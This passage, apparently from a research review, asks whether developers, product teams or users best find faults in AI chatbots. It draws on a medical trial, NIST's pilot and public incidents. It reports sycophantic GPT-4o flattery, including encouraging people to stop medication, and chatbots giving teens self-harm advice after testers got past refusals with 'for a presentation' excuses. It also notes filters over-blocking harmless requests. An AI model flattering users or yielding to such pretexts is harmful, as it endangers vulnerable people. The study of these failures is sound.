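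Six interviewees also worried about publicity. One company had invited users to test its models, and some users looked for the worst output they could get and posted it on social media. Deng and colleagues suggest a rule from computer security, under which a tester reports a flaw privately and may publish it after the company has had a fixed time to fix it. This would protect companies from surprises and give testers some leverage, though only if the company cannot remove them for using it.

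The interviewees were enthusiastic about involving users in testing. They were all in the United States, mostly at large firms, and they spoke before most companies had products built on today's models. Companies that never involve users probably have worse problems than the interviewees' companies do.

All 12 said they paid the people they recruited. The Twitter users who tested its cropping were not paid, although the company gained a good deal of analysis from them. The work can also be unpleasant. People who have experienced racism or live with a disability are often best at spotting a demeaning answer, but asking for their help means asking them to look at more of what already hurts them. Deng and colleagues compare this to the psychological harm suffered by content moderators. For this reason, the WeAudit researchers started with students and did not ask marginalised communities to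 try an unfinished tool. Companies should pay testers for their time as well as their findings, let them choose which subjects they test, and use other methods where these would find the same fault.

Even a well-paid and varied group of users leaves out people who never use the product. If a doctor uses software to write up appointments, an error may harm a patient who doesn't know the software exists. Dai and colleagues would let patients, as well as the staff who use the tool, report such errors. Their example is a system that repeatedly makes mistakes about pregnancy complications, which a patient might notice first when she reads her notes. But she can report the mistake only if she sees the notes, knows that software wrote them and has somewhere to send a complaint. The hospital could print at the bottom of the notes that software wrote them and where to report errors.

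## Do tests of the model predict what happens in products and with people?

If a model's test scores predicted how well people would fare with the products built on it, product teams could check their own additions and rely on the developer for the rest. If the scores predict little, somebody has to test the whole product, probably with people. The main positions differ on how much the scores predict. Several studies provide evidence on this because they used more than one kind of test on the same systems.

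### Ten medical scenarios and 1,298 people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports a randomised trial in which members of the public used chatbots to decide what to do about a medical problem. The trial was the largest user study of its kind, according to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026).

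Three doctors wrote ten everyday scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a bleed around the brain. They revised them until they agreed which of five options, from self-care to calling an ambulance, was right for each. Four other doctors, without knowing the intended answers, listed the conditions that someone in each scenario should consider. The scenarios included irrelevant details about the patient's life, so readers had to work out what mattered.

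The researchers recruited adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups that resembled the national population. Three groups each used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each person read one or two scenarios, chose a course of action for each and named the conditions behind the choice. Each group supplied 600 responses. The researchers also gave the same scenarios and questions directly to the models.

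On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while people using the same models did so in under 34.5%. The control group did significantly better than the people with chatbots, with 1.76 times the odds of success. If the chatbot users succeeded a third of the time, the control group would have succeeded about 47% of the time. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, while people using them did so in under 44.2%, which was no better than the control group.

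The 60-point gap on conditions probably overstates how much accuracy was lost in conversation. An answer counted as correct if it named any condition on the doctors' list, and wrong conditions carried no penalty, so longer lists were more likely to count as correct. People named 1.33 conditions on average, and a model asked for every relevant condition may well name more. The choice of action does not have this problem, and the gap on that measure was only about 12 points. For Llama 3, it was small enough to be due to chance.

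The choice of action also matters more to the patient. A developer could have found out without recruiting anyone that its model got this choice wrong nearly half the time, and that alone would have been a good reason not to offer the model as a medical adviser. But it would have needed participants to learn that people did no better with the chatbot than with a search engine.

### Where the information was lost

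The transcripts show two separate losses:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Person names one afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first loss came from what people told the models and how the models responded. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the person's first message left out necessary information, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. In another conversation, the chatbot gave someone in Britain part of an American phone number and then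 the Australian emergency number.

The second loss came when people ignored correct suggestions. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition to 65.7% of its users, but at most 34.5% named one afterwards, so nearly half of those who saw a right answer did not use it. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions people then listed, 38.7% were correct, little better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random. One participant explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

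Patients are not entirely to blame for the first loss, because doctors ask questions rather than expect patients to know which symptoms matter. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), resident physicians and language models questioned the same kind of simulated patient about 60 difficult cases, with a limit of 20 turns. The physicians got 48% right, compared with 27% for the models, and needed 40% fewer turns. One model typically stopped after five turns and was right only a quarter of the time.

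Developers may therefore be able to fix some of the loss by training models to ask better questions. A product team could also add a structured interview, as K Health did with PatientGPT. Either would have to test whole conversations to find out whether the change worked.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

Testing with people is slow and expensive, so Bean and colleagues checked whether two cheaper tests would have predicted their results.

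The first was MedQA, a widely used benchmark of questions from medical licensing exams. The researchers picked 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios. In all 30 combinations of model and scenario, the model's exam score was higher than the share of people who named a relevant condition, and in 26 it was higher than the share who chose the right action. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while under 20% of its users succeeded.

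The exam scores also did little to predict which scenarios would go badly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because some topics had so few questions (six for tinnitus and ten for the bleed around the brain) that their scores were too imprecise to predict much.

The second test used simulated patients, which many teams now rely on to test chatbots. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, describe the symptoms in everyday language and consult one of the three models. Across 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right action in 57.3%.

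On conditions, the simulation reproduced more than half of the fall from 94.9%. A team that ran it would have learned that conversation makes the results worse, but not in which scenarios. If simulated patients predicted people's results perfectly, a scenario on which simulated patients scored ten points higher than on another would also be ten points higher for people, a slope of 1. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the choice of action, and zero or slightly negative for conditions. These estimates are rough because there were only ten scenarios per model, but all are well below 1.

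The simulated patients also varied much less than real people given the same scenario and chatbot. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one.

A better model does not necessarily make a better simulated person. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) compared people with characters played by recent models, looking at how behaviour varied with scores on a short test of reflective thinking. Some patterns matched. In both groups, for example, those with higher scores were more likely to plan to consult official hygiene records about a restaurant. Others did not:

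| Planned behaviour | People | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking friends or family about a medicine | 1.24 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Checking the sources a video cites | 0.99 | 1.74 | 1.63 | 1.24 |

The figures are odds ratios, and a value above 1 means that more reflective respondents were more likely to do the thing in question. Among real people, the more reflective were more likely to ask a friend about a medicine but no more likely to check a video's sources. Among simulated people, the more reflective tended to be less likely to ask a friend and were more likely to check sources. The researchers could not make the comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.6, because every simulated person got full marks on the test. A hospital that wanted to know how its chatbot handles hasty or confused patients would learn little from such a group.

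Simulated patients still let a team run thousands of conversations overnight and fix obvious faults before it recruits anyone. The team should compare them with real users before relying on them for more than that. *SimulatorArena* (2025) provides 909 conversations between people and language models for this purpose, on mathematics tutoring and writing documents, and *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) offers a general method for making the comparison. A hospital would have to use conversations with its own patients, because a simulator that imitates mathematics students well may not realistically imitate someone with chest pain.

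### Have newer models closed the gap?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024. Today's models are far more capable, so the gap may have narrowed. Later studies give only indirect evidence about whether it has, because they tested models alone, used simulated patients or recruited doctors.

Newer models are better at naming a disease when they have all the facts. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 cases, one stage at a time. All got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. But every model failed more than 80% of the time at the earlier stage of listing what might be wrong. The lead author, Arya Rao, said the models "struggle at the open-ended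 start of a case", when there is little information.

Patients always begin with a vague complaint, but most tests start after somebody has already turned it into a clinical problem. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this omission the "preformulation gap". Newer models may therefore still show much of the first loss that Bean and colleagues found.

General-purpose models also still misjudge urgency. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested GPT-5.5 and two other models on questions about breathing problems, worded as a patient might ask them. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three sometimes treated urgent cases as less urgent than they were and missed warning signs, particularly in the most serious scenarios.

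The format of a test can exaggerate such mistakes. An evaluation of ChatGPT Health found that it underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) replied that the evaluation had forced the chatbot to choose one of four letters and kept it from using outside information. In the reply's own tests, more natural conversations raised accuracy by 6.4 points. In a single case, changing the required answer format could move a model from 0% correct to 100%. The results of a model test and a product test may therefore differ partly because the answers were collected differently. Bean and colleagues largely avoided this problem for the choice of action, since people and models picked from the same five options.

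The second loss depends on what people do with good advice, which a more capable model will not necessarily change. Even experts have trouble telling good advice from bad, as the title of *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) indicates, though doctors at least know enough to benefit on balance. Bean and colleagues were unsure whether better models would help the public or only widen the gap between a model's knowledge and what its users get from it.

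Part of the difficulty is that trials with people take so long. This one appeared 16 months after the last participant finished, and by then newer models had replaced all three that it tested. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shortcut for studies of how much AI helps people to cause harm. Researchers would use existing trials to estimate how changes in benchmark scores translate into changes in what people can do, then apply that formula to each new model. They would run new trials only as spot checks or when the formula's prediction was worrying. The MedQA result is a bad sign for this idea, at least in medicine, because the formula needs benchmark scores that track what people achieve, and scores on MedQA, the most popular medical benchmark, barely did. Benchmarks that score whole conversations might work better, but confirming that would take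 more trials with people.

### The same advice for different people

Bean and colleagues judged each answer against one correct course of action, although whether advice is safe often depends on who receives it.

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, measured how much this affects safety scores. They wrote 48 questions about health and money, modelled on Reddit posts, and gave them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in health care or financial advice invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. The most vulnerable had several problems at once, such as a chronic illness, heavy debts and nobody to turn to. An LLM judge rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, with and without the client's profile.

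The judge rated the answers at about 5, or "safe", when it had no client profile. The same answers got 5 or 6 for clients of low vulnerability but about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable clients across all three models and both subjects.

Users often mention their circumstances when they ask for advice, so the researchers repeated the test with one, three or five personal facts added to each question. The models could now adapt their answers, and the scores for highly vulnerable clients rose to almost 4, still a point lower than the scores from a judge without the profile. It made little difference whether the added facts were the ones professionals considered most important or the ones users said they would mention, because the two lists were nearly the same. In practice, users may not mention these facts. In Bean's trial, more than half of the opening messages the researchers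 examined left out something important.

The size of the drop is uncertain. Kempermann and colleagues did not check the judge's ratings against those of experts, and the judge, a language model, might score any advice lower when the prompt describes someone as ill, poor and alone. The study also measured predicted rather than actual harm, since nobody acted on the advice. The direction of the result is easier to believe, because vulnerable people have less room for error.

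This is evidence against testing without a user in mind, not against testing by developers. A developer could use invented profiles like these before release, though a hospital has the advantage of real ones. If its chatbot can read medical records, the hospital can also test whether the advice changes when a patient's record gives a reason for it to.

### NIST's three levels

The seven applications in NIST's pilot each did one or more of three tasks: planning a trip, planning a meal and discussing a television series without giving away the plot. Annotators read 508 conversations from the fixed prompts, red teaming and field tests, and NIST combined their judgements with the testers' questionnaires into a risk score from 0 to 10, where a higher score meant more risk. It published three examples, each a different application on a different task:

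| Task | Model testing (fixed prompts) | Red teaming | Field testing | Field testing, same questions as model testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.13 |
| Television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 2.88 |
| Meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 2.84 |

The trip planner looked riskier in ordinary use than on the fixed prompts, while the meal planner looked less risky. These scores contradict the assumption, sometimes made by people who favour testing with users, that model tests always make a system look too safe.

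The last column is recalculated from NIST's detailed results, using only the five questions common to both levels. The model-testing score is the average of those five questions, which annotators answered, while the field-testing score also includes two more annotator questions and the testers' own opinions. With only the shared questions, every difference keeps the same direction, but the gap for the television application shrinks from 2.00 points to 0.59, so most of that gap came from the difference in questions.

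The fixed prompts probably explain the meal planner's high score. There were only eight, and several were awkward. One was a request for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better", and another was a request for the same food for someone with coeliac disease, followed by a complaint about the lack of cheese. People planning their own dinner may have asked for easier things. The trip planner had five fairly ordinary questions, and the television application had three, all about *Friends*. With so few prompts, replacing one or two could change a score a lot.

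The tasks also used stand-ins for real harms. Plot spoilers represented private or dangerous information, and false travel directions represented confident errors in general. Nobody knows whether an application that withholds spoilers would also protect a medical record. In 111 of 741 judgements, annotators could not tell whether an application had broken its rules. NIST warns against comparing one application's scores with another's, and was still working on ways to measure the uncertainty in the scores.

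NIST's pilot shows that the result for one product can depend heavily on how it is tested. It doesn't show how well a test of the bare model would have predicted any of these scores, because NIST ran even its fixed prompts on finished applications.

### What a benchmark score can hide

Better model tests could find some of the problems that current ones miss, such as the chatbot that gave opposite advice to two people with similar symptoms. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same question can get a safe answer one time and a dangerous one the next. In most safety benchmarks, the model answers each question only once, so the test can miss the dangerous answer.

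In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) gave four models about 225 prompts from the categories of AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark based on regulations and company policies. Each model answered each prompt three times in a shallow test and up to 100 times in a deep one. Models with similar scores in the shallow test had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two in the deep test. Some prompts that had seemed safe produced refusals on some tries and harmful answers on others, even at the setting meant to make a model least random.

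A prompt that draws a harmful answer 5% of the time has an 86% chance of seeming safe in three tries, but only a 0.6% chance in 100. Three tries are therefore too few to identify the unreliable prompts, which a developer needs to fix. If the tries are independent, though, three per prompt across hundreds of prompts will give the right failure rate on average, so Broadwater's conclusion that shallow tests systematically underestimate risk goes too far for the overall average. The twofold difference may also partly reflect scoring, since the two versions counted failures differently. Only one of the four models, GPT-4o, was a leading commercial system, and it was already old.

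Repeated sampling requires no users and no finished product, so a developer could do it before release. A hospital could do it too, using the 50 or so questions its patients ask most often.

A score can also hide which part of a system produced it. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), an updated version of the benchmark, tested 14 models with 2,680 harmful prompts in four languages. A refusal scored 1, a partial or evasive answer 0.5 and full compliance 0. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored a perfect 1.00 because a filter in the service the researchers used to access them blocked every prompt before it reached the model. The other 12 models scored between 0.17 and 0.89.

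The perfect scores show that the filters worked against these prompts, but they don't measure the safety of the models themselves, which other services may offer with different filters. They also don't measure usefulness. A filter that blocked every message would score 1.00 too, and the study did not measure how many harmless requests these filters stopped. In a hospital chatbot, blocking harmless requests could be the more serious fault, if a patient asking about an overdose got no answer. Developers should therefore publish results with and without the filter, along with the share of ordinary requests it blocks.

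Even the choice of prompts can change how models compare. With the same judge and scoring, Kimi K2 scored 0.81 and came fourth on the English prompts from 2024, but scored 0.62 and came ninth on the new ones. If results on one set of model-level prompts predict results on another this poorly, a product team has little reason to expect either set to predict much about its own product.

### Who would have noticed?

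These studies compare kinds of test, whereas the dispute is about who should run them. Bean's trial is the best designed. It has the three parts that Vaccaro and colleagues consider the minimum: people working without AI, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. Comparison with the first group showed that the chatbot users did worse than people with a search engine. But researchers ran all three parts, and no developer, product team or group of users was trying to find the faults.

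The participants were poorly placed to spot wrong answers because they didn't have what the researchers had, a set of right answers worked out in advance by seven doctors. In real life, someone who decided to stay at home with a bleed around the brain might have found out too late that this was a mistake.

Ordinary users may not notice when one chatbot is worse than another. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions like those patients ask. The physicians saw clear differences in accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while the laypeople rated all three chatbots favourably, with little difference between them. The lay sample was very small, and most of its members were young and well educated. In two of the three examples from NIST's pilot, the field testers' questionnaires also implied less risk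 than the annotators' labels did. The exception was the television application, perhaps because recognising a spoiler takes no expertise.

Users can therefore reveal a failure without being able to report it. Bean's participants did so by behaving as people normally do, while experts checked the results. The Gujarati speaker and the Pakistani student instead recognised faults that the experts missed, which requires a different kind of test. To observe failures in ordinary behaviour, a team needs a varied group of people and a list of correct answers. To find faults that experts miss, it needs people with particular knowledge and a way for them to explain what they saw.

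It is equally uncertain whether product teams would have caught these failures. A hospital that watched patients use its chatbot, with clinicians reading every conversation, might well have noticed that people left out symptoms and ignored good advice. A hospital that instead ran 100 written test cases through the chatbot would probably have got results closer to those of the models tested without users. The Singapore pilot could have provided some evidence, but its organisers did not collect the test results.

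A direct comparison would give the same product, with a set of known faults, to its developer, a product team and a group of users. Each would have the same number of hours to test it, and the experimenters would count the faults each found. Some of the faults would have to appear only in conversation, or the developer would have an unfair advantage. Until someone runs such an experiment, the case for testing medical chatbots with people is much stronger than the case for any particular organisation doing it, and OpenAI could recruit 1,298 people more easily than most hospitals could.

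## Failures that reached the public, and who found them

Without such an experiment, people who argue about who should test usually point to failures that made the news. In one well-documented case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, in April 2025 and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. Some of OpenAI's own staff had noticed that something was wrong before the release, so this was not a clear case of the public finding what a developer had missed.

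### The GPT-4o update

To train an update, OpenAI has the model write answers, scores them on several reward signals, and adjusts the model to favor answers that score well. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings people give in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company thinks the changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check, because people tend to reward agreement.

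OpenAI then ran three kinds of check on the model's general behaviour:

| Check | What OpenAI did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Ran fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| Trial with users (an A/B test) | Gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |
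| Expert testers | Had experienced staff talk to the model and judge its manner | Some said it "felt" slightly off |

The separate safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, along with some high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of the release checks measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The company released the model because its numbers were good, despite a few testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

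For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They describe a sharper disagreement than OpenAI does. People in the trial were more likely to return daily to the new version, called HH internally, but the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some worried more about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if nobody raised the Slack concerns in the formal review.

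The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that another user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, which ChatGPT supplied. Dai and colleagues mention posts in which ChatGPT encouraged people to stop taking their medication. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

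### Who could have caught it

OpenAI could have caught the fault with a fairly simple test. Testers can present a bad plan as their own and record whether the model points out the flaw, or ask the same question twice, stating opposite opinions, and see whether the answer changes. If the old version praised 20% of 200 bad business plans and the new version praised 50% of them, the difference would be more than six times its standard error. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged the behaviour.

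OpenAI put this update straight into its own product, ChatGPT, so no outside product team could test it before it reached the public. Users tried it in a trial and liked it. The trial collected ratings and usage, which will not reveal a fault that people like. Someone who receives a compliment may well click thumbs-up without knowing that everybody else is getting the same one. On social media, people could compare conversations and see ChatGPT praising terrible ideas. These complaints may not conflict with the trial's results. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so most of them could have enjoyed the new version while a vocal minority complained.

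In a short first account, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and promised more testing by users before release. Willison (2025), a software developer, found that account "relatively thin" but compared the longer second one to a good report on a service outage. In the second account, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release checks, give more weight to its expert testers, and in some cases let volunteers try a model early and comment directly. It also promised to treat behavioural problems, such as those with personality or reliability, as a reason to block a launch even when trial results looked good. That last promise deals most directly with what went wrong, since OpenAI had overruled its testers' objections. The new tests will catch flattery, but they may miss a different fault that testers notice only as a feeling that something is wrong.

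### What the outcry missed

The rollback did not remove all the flattery. OpenAI restored a version from late March, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. He and other leaders had received puzzling emails in March from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Dai and colleagues point out that people on Reddit described severe mental health crises that had often been going on for weeks, so the April update could not be the whole cause.

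The New York Times later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These conversations did far more harm than ChatGPT's praise for a soggy cereal cafe, but they did not lead to a rollback. They were private and developed slowly, and each looked like an isolated case. OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of distress.

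Users, relatives and journalists could find such cases, but only OpenAI could count them. After it released GPT-5 in August 2025, its safety team analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people. The figure does not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, because some of those people would have been ill anyway.

### A teddy bear that talked about matches

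In November 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published Murray, Cross and colleagues' *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, which covered toys that contain chatbots. One of them, a teddy bear called Kumma made by the Singapore-based company FoloToy, gave details of how to find and light matches and talked in depth about sex when the researchers prompted it, according to OPB's *Consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025). Walker's *FoloToy AI toy bear ‘Kumma’ speaks of sex, knives and pills* reported that the problems appeared almost as soon as testing began.

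The fault seems to have been mainly in the product. The bear reportedly ran on GPT-4o. A chatbot should tell an adult how to light a match, but the same answer is dangerous when a toy gives it to a child, so the model could rightly have passed a test done without the toy. Two other toys, Curio's Grok and Miko 3, behaved more consistently in PIRG's tests, according to Particle.news' *AI Teddy Bear Pulled After Watchdog Finds Sexual, Dangerous Guidance*. This suggests that a toymaker can do better, although a difference between the underlying models could also explain the results.

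FoloToy could probably have found the problem in an afternoon by asking the bear what a child might ask. After the report, the company suspended sales of all its products and announced a "company-wide, end-to-end safety audit", according to Notebookcheck's *ChuckyGPT* (2025). OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access for breaking its rules on minors. It told Fox Business that these rules apply to everyone who builds on its models and that it monitors and enforces them (*Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*), but it acted only after PIRG had published. The case strongly supports testing the finished product, though it gives little reason to expect product teams to do so unless someone makes them.

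### Adults posing as 13-year-olds

Three months earlier, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, had posed as three 13-year-olds using ChatGPT. One talked about self-harm and suicide, one about eating disorders and one about drugs and alcohol. Each had 20 prewritten prompts, according to Vilcarino's *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis* (2025). CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025) reports that ChatGPT gave one of them advice on self-harm within two minutes.

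The Star's *New study sheds light on ChatGPT's alarming interactions with teens* (2025) reports that the group then repeated its questions on a larger scale and classed more than half of 1,200 responses as dangerous. CCDH wrote the prompts to look for harm and classified the responses itself, so the figure doesn't show how often teenagers get dangerous advice when they use ChatGPT. ChatGPT also often gave warnings and crisis hotlines. But the researchers could get past a refusal with an excuse that a real 13-year-old could easily think of: they claimed that the information was "for a presentation" or for a friend, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*.

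*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) attributes such gaps to the makeup of developers' red teams, which consist mostly of adult technical professionals who test for failures they can imagine from their own position. That explanation doesn't fit this case well, because CCDH's testers were not children either. Someone at OpenAI had also seen this kind of failure years earlier. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, asked the company's technology about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the New York Times that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." CCDH made a known kind of failure public and showed that it persisted in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

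Developers can now test for much of this before release. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 prompts written with help from language models. Some are written as if by children confiding in a chatbot, and others as if by people who want to use one to harm a child. A clinical psychologist and a child-protection worker reviewed prompts in their own fields. A panel of LLM judges graded answers from seven leading models and found between 2% and 58% of them unacceptable, depending on the model. Some answers are hard to classify, and two parents who rated the same set agreed only 78% of the time. Even so, disagreement over borderline answers is unlikely to explain such a large difference between models.

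### Faults caught before release

Hartford HealthCare's PatientGPT is a rare public example of testers finding faults before patients could encounter them. Outsiders learned the failure rate, but not how long the testers took to find the failures or which ones the team fixed.

A finding before release can also take months to interpret. In 2024 OpenAI gave outside red teamers early access to a more humanlike voice for ChatGPT. The testers thanked the chatbot more often than usual, and some told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. The new voice prompted OpenAI to work with MIT researchers on a survey of more than 4,000 users and a month-long study of 981 people. The testers' reactions had pointed to a real concern, but the voice turned out to make no difference. The people with the worst mental and social outcomes were those who used ChatGPT most, which may mean that heavy use harmed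 them or that unhappy people used it more.

Most faults that a company catches leave even less of a record. Suppose two companies' products each have 100 faults, and one company catches 95 before release while the other catches 50. If users find the rest and newspapers report them, the public record contains five failures for the first company and 50 for the second, all found by users. A reader could conclude from either record, just as easily, that developers never find anything.

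The faults that reach the public also get unequal attention, because people on social media are more likely to share those that make good posts, as the April flattery did. A fault that affects only a few people may never be recorded, no matter who noticed it first.

Companies' public filings add little information. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the involved companies' filings to the US financial regulator. In 950 cases, neither the filing in force when the incident began nor the next one disclosed that type of risk. These filings are for investors and do not list test results, so they are a weak guide to what a company knew. But *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) pointed out that developers have an incentive to report mainly good news.

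### What incident databases record

The AI Incident Database, a public archive that relies on news stories and other published documents, records the alleged developer, the deployer, the people harmed, the system involved and who submitted each report. Neither the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, by Atherton and McGregor (2026), nor the list of fields in *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) includes a field for who first noticed the failure.

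The person who submitted an incident is usually a poor substitute for the person who found the failure. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that four named people had submitted about half of the database's 657 incidents as of May 2024. Daniel Atherton, who also co-wrote the guide, submitted the most, with 149. These submitters mostly collect reports of failures that somebody else found. The Guardian alone was the source of 143 reports.

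The database's rules also exclude many faults that testing stops. To count as a near miss, an event must come close to causing harm and be stopped by something outside the system. Editors can record an incident if a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down. They also normally leave out a lawyer's draft with invented citations if someone catches it before filing. These rules make sense for an archive of harm, but they make it useless for counting successful tests. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to treat the archive as complete, and they expect it to over-represent rich countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and reports in English.

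Other schemes also don't record who discovered a fault. The MIT AI Risk Repository sorts incidents by attributes such as type of risk, timing and severity. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting*, a standard published in March 2026 by the European standards body ETSI, comes closer because it requires submitters to give their affiliation, with options that include developer, user and affected person. But if a developer's employee submitted a fault that a user had discovered, the form would not show that the user found it.

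Databases could add fields for who first noticed the failure, when, and how, though editors would sometimes struggle to fill them in. The first person to notice GPT-4o's flattery, for example, might have been an expert tester, someone who emailed Altman in March, or a user who posted a screenshot in April. Recording all three would be more useful than choosing one, because it would show how long it took for a warning to get a response.

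Even with those fields, nobody could calculate a failure rate from the records. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which collects failures of AI agents, does not support one because public reports rarely show how much people used a system. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) notes that a system with more users may accumulate more failures without being less reliable.

### Estimating what nobody found

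A developer and a group of users could learn more by comparing complete lists of the faults they found. If the developer found 40 faults in a product and the users found 30, with ten on both lists, then together they found 60 different faults. They could use the overlap to estimate how many faults they both missed.

The users found ten of the developer's 40 faults, or a quarter. If they were equally likely to find any fault, whether or not the developer had found it, their 30 faults are also about a quarter of the total:

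N = 40 × 30 / 10 = 120

So about 60 faults remain unfound. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals by marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Eick and others applied it to software by treating each inspector's list of defects as one catch, as *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) recounts.

The estimate is rough even when its assumptions hold. Chapman's standard correction for small numbers gives (41 × 31) / 11 − 1, or about 115 faults. The usual 95% interval runs from about 70 to 160, so roughly 10 to 100 faults could remain. The correction also gives a result when the two lists share no faults, where the simple formula would divide by zero, but that result can mislead. In an example from *Context Engineering* (2026), one reviewer found no defects and the other found 12. The corrected estimate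 is 12 in total, which implies that none remain, but one reviewer finding nothing is no evidence of that.

A bigger problem is that the two searches are not independent. Some faults are obvious, and both sides find them. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Other faults suit one side. Developers look for help with weapons, while users notice bad advice in Gujarati, which makes the overlap too small and the estimate too high. All three of these invented products would be expected to produce lists of 40 and 30 with ten in common:

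| What the faults are like | Real total | Still unfound |
|---|---|---|
| All are equally easy to find | 120 | 60 |
| 20 are obvious, and each side finds 60% of them; 180 are hidden, and the developer finds about 16% and users 10% | 200 | 140 |
| 50 are technical, and the developer finds 60% and users 20%; 50 are everyday, and the developer finds 20% and users 40% | 100 | 40 |

The company could not tell from the two lists which row it was in. Theodoro (2026) shows how serious this problem can be in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, which uses overlapping logs to estimate how many of an AI agent's actions no log had captured. The true number was known. When the logs lost records at random, about 95% of the intervals contained it, as they should. When actions that one log could not capture were a fifth more likely to be missing from the others, only 19% of the intervals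 contained it. These intervals were barely wider than before, so their width gave no sign of the error.

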